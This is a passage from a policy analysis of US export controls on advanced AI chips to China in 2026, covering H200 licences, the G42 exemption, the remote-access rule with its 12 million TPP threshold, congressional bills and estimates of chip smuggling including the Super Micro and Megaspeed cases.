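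The chips ByteDance was approved to buy from Nvidia and AMD total roughly 2.75 billion TPP, more than the 1.9 billion the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a trusted company in early 2026. If ByteDance had received all the chips and combined them in one place, the cluster would have been large enough, by BIS's estimate, to train the most advanced models of early 2025. Combining them would be hard, because Nvidia and AMD chips use different software and networking, and ByteDance needs many of its chips to serve its hundreds of millions of users.

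Under the 50 percent limit, Nvidia and AMD could deliver all 879,868 approved chips only if they had shipped at least 1.76 million of the same models to American customers. AMD's approvals for Tencent, ByteDance and DiDi alone total about 225,000 chips, which would require AMD to have sold about 450,000 MI325Xs in the United States. BIS could use the data in AMD's applications to check whether it sold that many.

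#### Companies on the Pentagon's list

Critics focused on who the buyers were. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Defense Department's list of companies that it says work with China's military. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the former White House official Chris McGuire calls it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips were for such companies. He doubts that Commerce seriously reviewed the national security risks.

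His percentage is right for the Pentagon's list as of November, since the four companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent. But RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) notes that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD joined the list only in June 2026, after the approvals. Tencent had been on it since January 2025, so BIS knowingly approved 150,000 chips, or 17 percent, for a company the Pentagon had already named. This was legal because the Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not itself prohibit exports.

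The January rule uses a narrower test than the Pentagon's list. Sellers must certify that the buyer is not a "military end user" as the EAR define it, and a large internet company may fall outside that definition even if the Pentagon considers it linked to the military. Commerce defended its approvals by pointing to the rule's security requirements. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that found about two dozen approved Chinese buyers and server assemblers, some with ties to blacklisted companies or military suppliers.

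### What reached China

BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that deliveries had begun. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) quotes him as saying there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

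Nvidia's accounts show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter, up from less than 1 percent the quarter before. At the assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, or 11 percent of the approved total. The true number of H200s is probably lower, since a Bloomberg report describes the sales as less advanced chips.

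US licence conditions can explain part of the shortfall. Sellers had to arrange testing, supply data on American orders and obtain customer lists from Chinese companies, which may not have wanted to share them with the US government.

China also limits purchases. In the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and, according to press reports, discouraged companies from buying it. This fits the pattern described in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, in which Beijing pursues technological self-reliance and restricts foreign companies' market access as Chinese companies improve. A government following that policy would allow imports where Huawei cannot yet meet demand and reduce them later. The approval figures do not show how many of the missing chips Beijing refused and how many fell through for other reasons.

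### The case for selling, and the case against

The administration's main defence, reported in Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), is that the chips are generations behind the latest technology. By the end of 2026 Nvidia was selling Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so the H200 was two generations behind.

FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, compares the H200 with the chips China can make itself. It argues that even limited sales help the Chinese military and AI industry by closing a gap in quality. For a government that wants to deny China a capability, this comparison is more useful than one with Vera Rubin, because a Chinese laboratory that can't get Vera Rubin has to choose between an H200 and a Huawei chip. For a government that only wants to keep a lead, how far the H200 trails Vera Rubin also matters.

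Supporters also argue that keeping Nvidia out would give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article critical of Nvidia, calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that a Chinese company that buys an H200 buys one fewer Huawei chip. As long as Chinese companies cannot get enough of either, they will probably buy both, and the sale will add to China's computing power without taking a customer from Huawei. The second is that Beijing would let American chips compete freely. If it restricts them whenever Huawei catches up, Huawei will have a protected market whatever Washington decides.

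Opponents also object on legal grounds. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* reports on a letter to Kessler in which Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the Export Control Reform Act, which makes it American policy to restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They pointed out that the Justice Department had recently called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications". This is a strong argument that the licences go against the law's purpose, but a weaker basis for a court case, because the act gives officials wide discretion and courts cannot review most decisions made under it.

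Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reports that lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 played down fears that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. They still warned that more American chips could greatly advance Beijing's AI and military plans. On that view, selling the chips would give up an advantage that the United States already has.

### Congress tries to set the limits

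Congress first tried to protect American buyers through the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the annual defence bill in December 2025. The January rule's supply tests offer some of the same protection, but BIS relies on sellers to certify that American orders will not suffer, and it can repeal the tests without asking Congress.

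The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced that month, would treat chip sales more like arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the original draft required the government to notify Congress before selling adversaries any chip at least as capable as the H20. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the revised bill would require a licence to sell chips above one performance threshold and ban sales to China of chips above a higher one. Congress could block an individual licence by joint resolution.

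The ban above the higher threshold is the stronger part of the bill, because the president could veto a joint resolution blocking a sale, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. Congress can block arms sales in a similar way, and President Trump vetoed its attempts to do so in his first term. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the chip bill because he thought it would limit the president's freedom in dealing with China, which its supporters see as its purpose.

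The bill stalled until the autumn. Nvidia's sales drew new attention in October and November 2026 because of reports that American intelligence officials suspected a woman close to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese asset. Huang has said he never believed she was a spy. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and would take control in January, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms while they still held the majority.

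By early December the leaders of both parties had agreed to include the bill in the final defence package, along with measures on chipmaking equipment and on tracking chips after sale. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that this version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

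An 18-month ban on Blackwell would put the administration's current policy into law, since BIS presumes denial for such chips and President Trump has repeatedly supported keeping them from China. H200 sales could apparently continue under licence, with closer scrutiny from Congress. A later president who wanted to allow Blackwell sales would have to wait for the ban to expire or persuade Congress to repeal it. That is a bigger obstacle than a BIS rule, which an administration can replace quickly.

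### A licence for a chip, an exemption for a company

In licensing the H200 for China, BIS asks first what the chip can do. In exempting G42, it asked first who the buyer was.

| | H200 for a Chinese company | AI chips for G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available | Those below both performance limits | All advanced AI chips |
| Quantity | Whatever the licence allows, within half of American shipments | No limit |
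| Payment | 25 percent tariff | None per chip, though the Emirates promised matching investment |
| Information before delivery | Quantity, security measures and remote users from eight countries | None required by the July rule |
| What ends the permission | The licence expires, or BIS revokes it | The approval lapses in April 2027 unless BIS extends it |

Officials can verify a limit on chip performance by having a laboratory measure the H200's TPP before export, but they can't test in advance whether a company will keep its promises. A chip's performance also stays the same when its owner changes, so the limit still holds if Chinese buyers resell hardware to people BIS never reviewed.

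But limiting each chip's performance does not limit a cluster's total computing power. TPP adds up across chips, so 100,000 H200s have as much TPP as 44,000 B200s, though they use more electricity and need more complicated networking. A regulator who relies on chip limits therefore also needs to limit quantity, which BIS did for China but not for G42.

Approving a company works well when the government expects to trust it with each new generation of hardware. BIS would not have to revise G42's status when Nvidia replaced Vera Rubin, whereas the fixed limits for China fall further behind the newest chips each year unless officials raise them. Companies that sell to China therefore have a lasting reason to lobby for higher limits, much as Emirati companies have reason to lobby for a place on the list.

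Mast could publish the figures on sales to China because every sale needed a licence application. BIS has no such applications on file for the chips G42 has ordered since July 2026.

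## Controlling who uses the chips after delivery

Until November 2026, the EAR did not clearly stop a Chinese company from renting an H200 in Malaysia or Singapore to train a model. The company could send data and instructions over a network and get results back while the chip stayed in its rack.

In earlier advice quoted by WilmerHale, BIS treated such rentals as a service outside the EAR. An exporter that had checked that a Malaysian buyer was really Malaysian therefore had little reason to ask about the buyer's tenants, unless it saw signs of weapons or military-intelligence work.

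According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for the chips fell in China while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers. Some of those chips probably went on to China, according to the article, but a company had little reason to smuggle chips it could apparently rent lawfully. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added about 3 GW of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

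BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR on 19 November 2026 to address remote access. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS now treats remote access as a form of diversion that can raise the same concerns as shipping the chips to China.

### The 12 million threshold

Section 744.24 requires an exporter to get a licence for chips it knows are going to a foreign data centre that gives D:5 or Macau companies access to more than 12 million TPP. No licence exception applies, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

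With the H100 or H200 at 15,840 TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6

A data centre can therefore rent Chinese companies up to 757 of these chips without a licence, a figure press reports round to 750. National Law Review calculates that it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | About 15,840 | 758 |
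| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300, a later Blackwell chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is low. In May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to check data centres above 10 MW, but 334 B200s need less than 1 MW. BIS had also approved sales of 75,000 chips to Alibaba in China, about a hundred times as many as Alibaba can now rent in a Malaysian data centre without a licence.

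TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not limit how long a tenant can use the chips. A tenant that ran 757 H100s at their full 16-bit speed for a year would perform:

757 × 990 trillion × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

That is less than a quarter of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have started controlling a model's weights, and chips run well below full speed in real training. A tenant below the threshold therefore can't train a frontier model in a year, which fits BIS's stated aim of undermining Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. The tenant can still adapt an existing model or run one for its customers.

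A tenant might try to get more chips by spreading its work over several sites. BIS therefore adds up a tenant's access across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data to operate as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital, so a cloud company can't avoid the limit by splitting a tenant's work between pooled sites in Johor and Jakarta. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

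The definition works less well against a tenant that rents 700 H100s from each of five competing companies. The companies' data centres do not operate as a unified whole, and no single operator would see the total. Training one model across all five companies' chips would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but the tenant could easily serve some of its users from each company's chips.

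Lawyers differ slightly on whose access counts towards the 12 million. BIS refers to "companies" in the plural, and WilmerHale describes the total as the access that companies covered by the rule receive at a data centre. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 80 H100s each would together exceed the limit. Katten describes the threshold as applying to a single company and advises operators to track it for each customer group. An operator that wants to be safe would add up the access of all its Chinese tenants.

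The control does not apply inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule's wording doesn't cover computing power rented from an American site. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24, but renting them in Japan would trigger it. American authorities can inspect a data centre in Texas far more easily than one in Japan, but the tenant gets the same computing power from either.

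### Knowing the customer's customers

A chip supplier rarely deals with the tenants of the data centre it supplies, but it can't simply claim ignorance of how they use the chips. The EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable. BIS also requires the supplier to obtain enough information about the data centre's customer checks to show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping, or BIS will presume that it knew.

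The checks have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies from D:5 countries and Macau. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. The licence requirement itself depends on headquarters, however, which leaves the status of some tenants uncertain. For example, if a Chinese investor owns only 20 percent of a Singaporean start-up but controls it through special voting rights, the data centre has to find this out, but it is unclear whether the licence requirement applies. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the rule as covering companies that Chinese persons own or control.

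BIS counts chips that a foreign tenant uses to train a model for a Chinese client. Holland & Knight notes that it also counts access for a tenant that is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". Read literally, this wording could cover ordinary business. If a French developer rented 2,000 H100s in Ireland and sold its finished model to a Chinese carmaker, the Irish data centre might come under the control. The data centre would have to know who buys its tenant's products, and guess whether all 2,000 chips count or only those that serve the Chinese client.

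Katten recommends that data centres write the rules into their contracts, including bans on Chinese use and resale and rights to audit, suspend or drop a tenant. It also advises banks to check for export-control problems before lending to a data centre, because repayment depends on rent that a missing licence could cut off.

### Tenants who arrive later

A data centre that has no Chinese tenants when its chips arrive may have several a year later. If their total passes the threshold, the operator needs its own licence, because BIS treats the change in use as an in-country transfer, as if the operator had sold the chips. WilmerHale notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

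A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's permission. This warning matters most in countries such as Japan and Germany, where ordinary buyers need no licence and might otherwise never learn of the restriction.

The control also applies when the chips are built into foreign equipment. A foreign-made product with only a small share of American parts normally falls outside the EAR, but sellers cannot use that allowance if they know the product is for a restricted data-centre use.

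BIS also gave itself a way to act before a supplier has knowledge. It can inform a company that particular shipments need a licence because they carry an unacceptable risk, much as it did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025.

Data centres that already rented a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies "face future export restrictions" if they miss the 90-day licence deadline of 17 February 2027. BIS did not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP. The requirements have applied to new shipments since 19 November 2026, although some coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, reported that they would take effect in 90 days.

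### The exception for recommender systems

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad to choose which videos or products to show their customers. BIS decided that this work does not pose the same threat to national security and exempted "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it provided and what checks it made.

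The exception could be valuable to a company like ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. But it covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, and access provided only for those systems. A tenant that used 2,000 H100s to rank videos and 100 more to run a chatbot would apparently lose the exception. This mixed use would be hard to detect, because the same chip can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight. The operator would have to monitor how its tenant uses the chips or rely on the tenant's word.

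Katten found a contradiction in BIS's rule. The regulation exempts recommender systems without a time limit, but in the preamble BIS wrote that operators serving them could continue for 90 days and would then need a licence. The regulation should prevail, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### The same tenant in Malaysia and the Emirates

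Suppose a Malaysian-owned cloud company has 10,000 H200s in Johor, which it bought before Malaysia came under the licence requirement. Its only Chinese tenant is an app developer that rents 750 of them, or 11.88 million TPP. In January 2027 the tenant asks for 50 more, which would bring its total to 800 chips, or 12.67 million TPP. The cloud company needs a licence before it agrees, even though no chip would cross a border or change owners. It can avoid applying by offering only seven more chips.

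If the tenant had already been using 800 chips when the rule took effect, the company would have until 17 February to get a licence. It could presumably also cut the tenant back to 757.

Now suppose the company keeps the 800-chip tenant under licence and orders 2,000 new chips for its Southeast Asian customers. Its supplier needs a licence both because the chips are going to a Malaysian company in Malaysia and because of the Chinese tenant. BIS controls shipments to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than the threshold amount, and the wording does not limit this to the chips they use. A tenant with 8 percent of the original site therefore affects every later delivery.

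Suppliers normally need no licence to send chips to Core42, the G42 cloud subsidiary on the approved-entity list. If Core42 had 10,000 H200s in Abu Dhabi and no Chinese tenants, its supplier could send 2,000 more immediately. If Core42 had a Chinese tenant using 800 chips, the supplier would need a licence, because Core42's approval does not lift controls on how chips are used.

| | Malaysian cloud company | Core42 |
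|---|---|---|
| New chips, no Chinese tenant | Licence, case by case | No licence |
| New chips, Chinese tenant with 800 H200s | Licence, case by case | Licence, case by case |
| Existing tenant grows from 750 to 800 H200s | Operator needs a licence | Operator needs a licence |

Core42 would thus lose its exemption at that site and any linked ones over a single tenant. It would then be worse off than an unlisted Emirati competitor with no Chinese customers, because BIS reviews that competitor's applications with a presumption of approval. To keep the exemption, Core42 could turn the tenant away, limit it to 757 chips or house it in a separate, unlinked data centre.

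The control may still be harder to enforce against Core42, because a supplier shipping to Abu Dhabi decides for itself whether it needs to apply for a licence, based on what Core42 tells it. A supplier shipping to Malaysia has to apply anyway, so officials can ask about tenants.

### "For an entity"

Besides the new control, BIS relies on its broad reading of the 2023 headquarters rule. Under that reading, chips count as exported "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company bought them or uses more than half of the data centre's computing power.

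The half-share test applies to some tenants below the 12 million TPP threshold. In a data centre with 1,000 H200s, a Chinese tenant using 600 is below the threshold but uses 60 percent of the chips. The two tests set the same limit in a data centre with about 1,515 H200s, where half the chips total 12 million TPP. In a larger data centre, a growing tenant reaches the 12 million threshold first.

The review policy also differs. Sales to or for a Chinese company generally face a presumption of denial, but BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.24 case by case. The 800-chip tenant might therefore be acceptable in a data centre with 10,000 chips and have almost no chance of approval in one with 1,500, although it would have the same computing power in both.

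The wording gives BIS's reading some support, because "for" is broader than "to". If ByteDance had paid for 5,000 chips and had a Malaysian company install them for its sole use, most people would say the chips were for ByteDance. A company that took part in such an arrangement would have trouble claiming that BIS's reading surprised it.

BIS's argument is weaker for a data centre that bought its own chips and later rented more than half of them to a Chinese tenant. National Law Review, which mocks BIS's position, points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing power delivered as a service. The 50 percent figure comes from BIS's 2026 explanation. BIS's earlier advice on cloud services also counts against its reading. So does its May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies, which would have been largely unnecessary if chips used mainly by Chinese tenants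 had required a licence since 2023.

If BIS is right, some exports to Southeast Asia since November 2023 were illegal, and General Prohibition 10 could bar suppliers who know this from repairing the servers. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before following BIS's advice to self-report, because self-reporting would concede a point the company might win. A company facing a penalty could argue that it had relied on BIS's own advice.

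### Whether BIS had the authority

WilmerHale also questions whether BIS had the legal power to issue all of the new rule. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. The rule controls what foreign data centres do for their customers, so BIS appears to be regulating a service provided by companies outside the United States.

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the law to foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services. The bill had some support from both parties, but Congress did not pass it. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the bill, and finds it notable that BIS went ahead without it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have, to avoid lawsuits. In the rule, BIS called the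 control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch.

BIS has a strong legal basis for stopping a shipment because of how the recipient will use the chips, and it has long done so for items bound for missile or nuclear projects. Its legal basis is weaker when a data centre takes on a new tenant, since BIS has to call the change a transfer. The 90-day deadline is the hardest part to justify, because a data centre that keeps serving the same tenant with the same chips has not exported or changed anything. WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift. That may be why BIS threatened such data centres with restrictions on future exports, which it clearly can impose.

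A foreign operator would find it hard to test these questions in court because the Export Control Reform Act shields most decisions from judicial review. The questions are more likely to come up when a company contests a penalty. Congress could settle them, but the Remote Access Security Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### A rule that BIS attributed to others

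The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally presents its rules as its own, but its announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the remote access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

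The Commerce Department, however, stood to gain from the rule, which came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, when Commerce's handling of chip exports was under attack. Shortly before, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Neither account explains why BIS named the other two bodies. In practice, much depends on how BIS uses its discretion, because it processes the applications and can be generous or strict in reviewing each case.

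### Responses

Tom's Hardware reports that earlier in November, before the rule appeared, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. That roughly matches BIS's half-share test but is much looser than the new control. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could follow Nvidia's instruction and still rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the threshold.

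Some analysts expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, predicted that higher costs would slow innovation at Chinese AI companies, according to a radio report from Beijing, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026). He also said that Chinese chipmakers now "have the whole Chinese market". This overstates their position, because BIS had licensed some sales of American chips to China, although few had arrived.

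How much the rule hurts Chinese developers depends on whether they can replace the chips they rented. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge told Pak that they still preferred Nvidia's chips and that Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand, but that this might change from 2027. If so, the rule will have its greatest effect in its first year or two. Steven Hai of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University said that Beijing wanted a shift to domestic chips in the long term, and pointed to the five-year plan's emphasis on homegrown innovation.

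Singapore and Malaysia promised to cooperate. A week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two figures could reveal missing hardware. For example, 10,000 B200s need roughly 20 MW, so a site that reported that many but used only 5 MW might be missing some of them. The comparison would not show who was renting the chips, which BIS now wants to know.

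Host governments have reason to help, since BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It threatened them with trade restrictions, new licence requirements and a downgrade of their status in the export-control system. The Emirates, which gained a better status only in July, would lose the most from a downgrade.

BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and can amend it afterwards. In early December, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the control as issued, with the 12 million threshold in place.

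## Checking whether the controls work

BIS's control on remote access took effect in November 2026, too recently for anyone to judge its results. The controls on chip shipments to China are four years old, and journalists, prosecutors and researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on how many chips reached China anyway. They know less about whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI, and almost nothing about how the companies that BIS exempted have behaved.

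### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers scale up from the cases that become public. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. For 2024, CNAS (2025) estimated 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, converts chips to H100 equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit speeds, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

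Epoch estimated total smuggling in two ways. It added up the diversion that indictments and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100 equivalents, then discounted this for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of sellers in China, where selling the chips is legal, by the volume each one handles. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, which gave a median of 700,000.

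The export-side figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes public. Suppose that 200,000 of the alleged H100 equivalents really did reach China:

200,000 ÷ 0.80 = 250,000

200,000 ÷ 0.25 = 800,000

200,000 ÷ 0.10 = 2,000,000

Epoch used a median detection rate of about 25 percent, based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. A note on the same page gives the upper limit as 60 percent. Its researchers argue that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That is a sensible reason to expect a higher rate than for drugs, but it isn't enough to estimate how much higher.

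| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds to low thousands | Not given |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | About 140,000 | About 103,000, as converted by Epoch |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 |

The later estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria projected his 2025 figure from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch based the Chinese side of its estimate on the CNAS method.

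Epoch's figures suggest that smugglers moved about three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. The number of chips rose by only two-thirds, but more of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, which are more powerful. Looser enforcement is one possible cause, but the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 also gave Chinese companies more reason to buy smuggled chips. Demand on the grey market seemed to fall when Washington relented in July. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch doesn't know whether demand recovered.

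#### What the estimates mean for each purpose

Epoch rounds the alleged cases up to 300,000 H100 equivalents and finds that this is about a quarter of the computing power China bought legally or made itself. That implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million. The last row below makes the crude assumption that doubling a country's computing power is worth six months of progress.

| | Low estimate | Median | High estimate |
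|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled H100 equivalents | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| China's total stock | 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 2.8 million |
| Smuggled share of the total | 19 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| American lead lost to smuggling | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |

Smuggling on this scale seriously weakens the controls but leaves most of the lead intact for a government that wants to stay 12 to 24 months ahead. The controls have done badly if the goal is denial, because even the low estimate is more than twice the roughly 120,000 H100s that BIS expected frontier training to need in early 2025. However, the chips would have to end up in one place for that training, and the reporting describes dozens of sellers supplying many buyers, often with a few hundred chips at a time.

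Officials can also add more to China's computing power through licences than smugglers do. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 equal about 950,000 H100s, well above Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled in the previous two years. Few of the approved chips arrived, mostly for reasons other than enforcement.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the diversion in Epoch's list, so the estimates depend on how well those two stand up.

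In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder Wally Liaw. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for itself. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these servers went on to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. At Epoch's ratio of price to computing power, that is about 29,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of a frontier training cluster at the time.

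*Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the three, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. A court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that servers went to China, but it doesn't establish how many. Epoch allowed for anything between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth.

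The evidence on Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, for about $4.6 billion, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch lists the missing 50,000 as alleged diversion, but its model allows that none of them reached China. Some might have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not count. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it by late November 2026.

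Megaspeed could also have served China without smuggling anything. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to Alibaba, a practice the regulations did not clearly forbid until November 2026. Estimates of smuggling leave out rented chips, so they understate the American computing power available to Chinese companies.

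#### Seventeen months to a blacklisting

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes what followed, based on a joint statement by Commerce and Justice. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. BIS put the company on the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection.

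Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months and that Commerce "has the pen". *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), published by RedState, a conservative site critical of the department's handling of the case, reports that the joint statement gave no reason for the delay. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia stopped supplying it; if he is right, the supplier's private ban was a poor substitute for a legal one.

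The listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which calls the unit's inclusion "erroneous". Suppliers got a 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

McGuire doubts that listing Megaspeed has much effect. BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends an Entity List restriction to more goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI processors in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under the EAR wherever they are made. That seems right for the H100 and anything faster, but the omission could still let Megaspeed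 buy slower processors and networking parts made abroad. For the advanced chips, the listing replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of denial.

Host governments have given some help. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data centres not to provide space or services to any of the seven companies. This could hurt Megaspeed more than the American listing, because it affects chips already installed. In Singapore, authorities held the passport of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, for eight months while asking for American help in tracing server shipments. RedState cites two people familiar with the case who said Washington gave them little help.

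### Reading BIS's enforcement record

Between 2018 and 2024, BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average. As of 26 June 2026, it had added none since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*).

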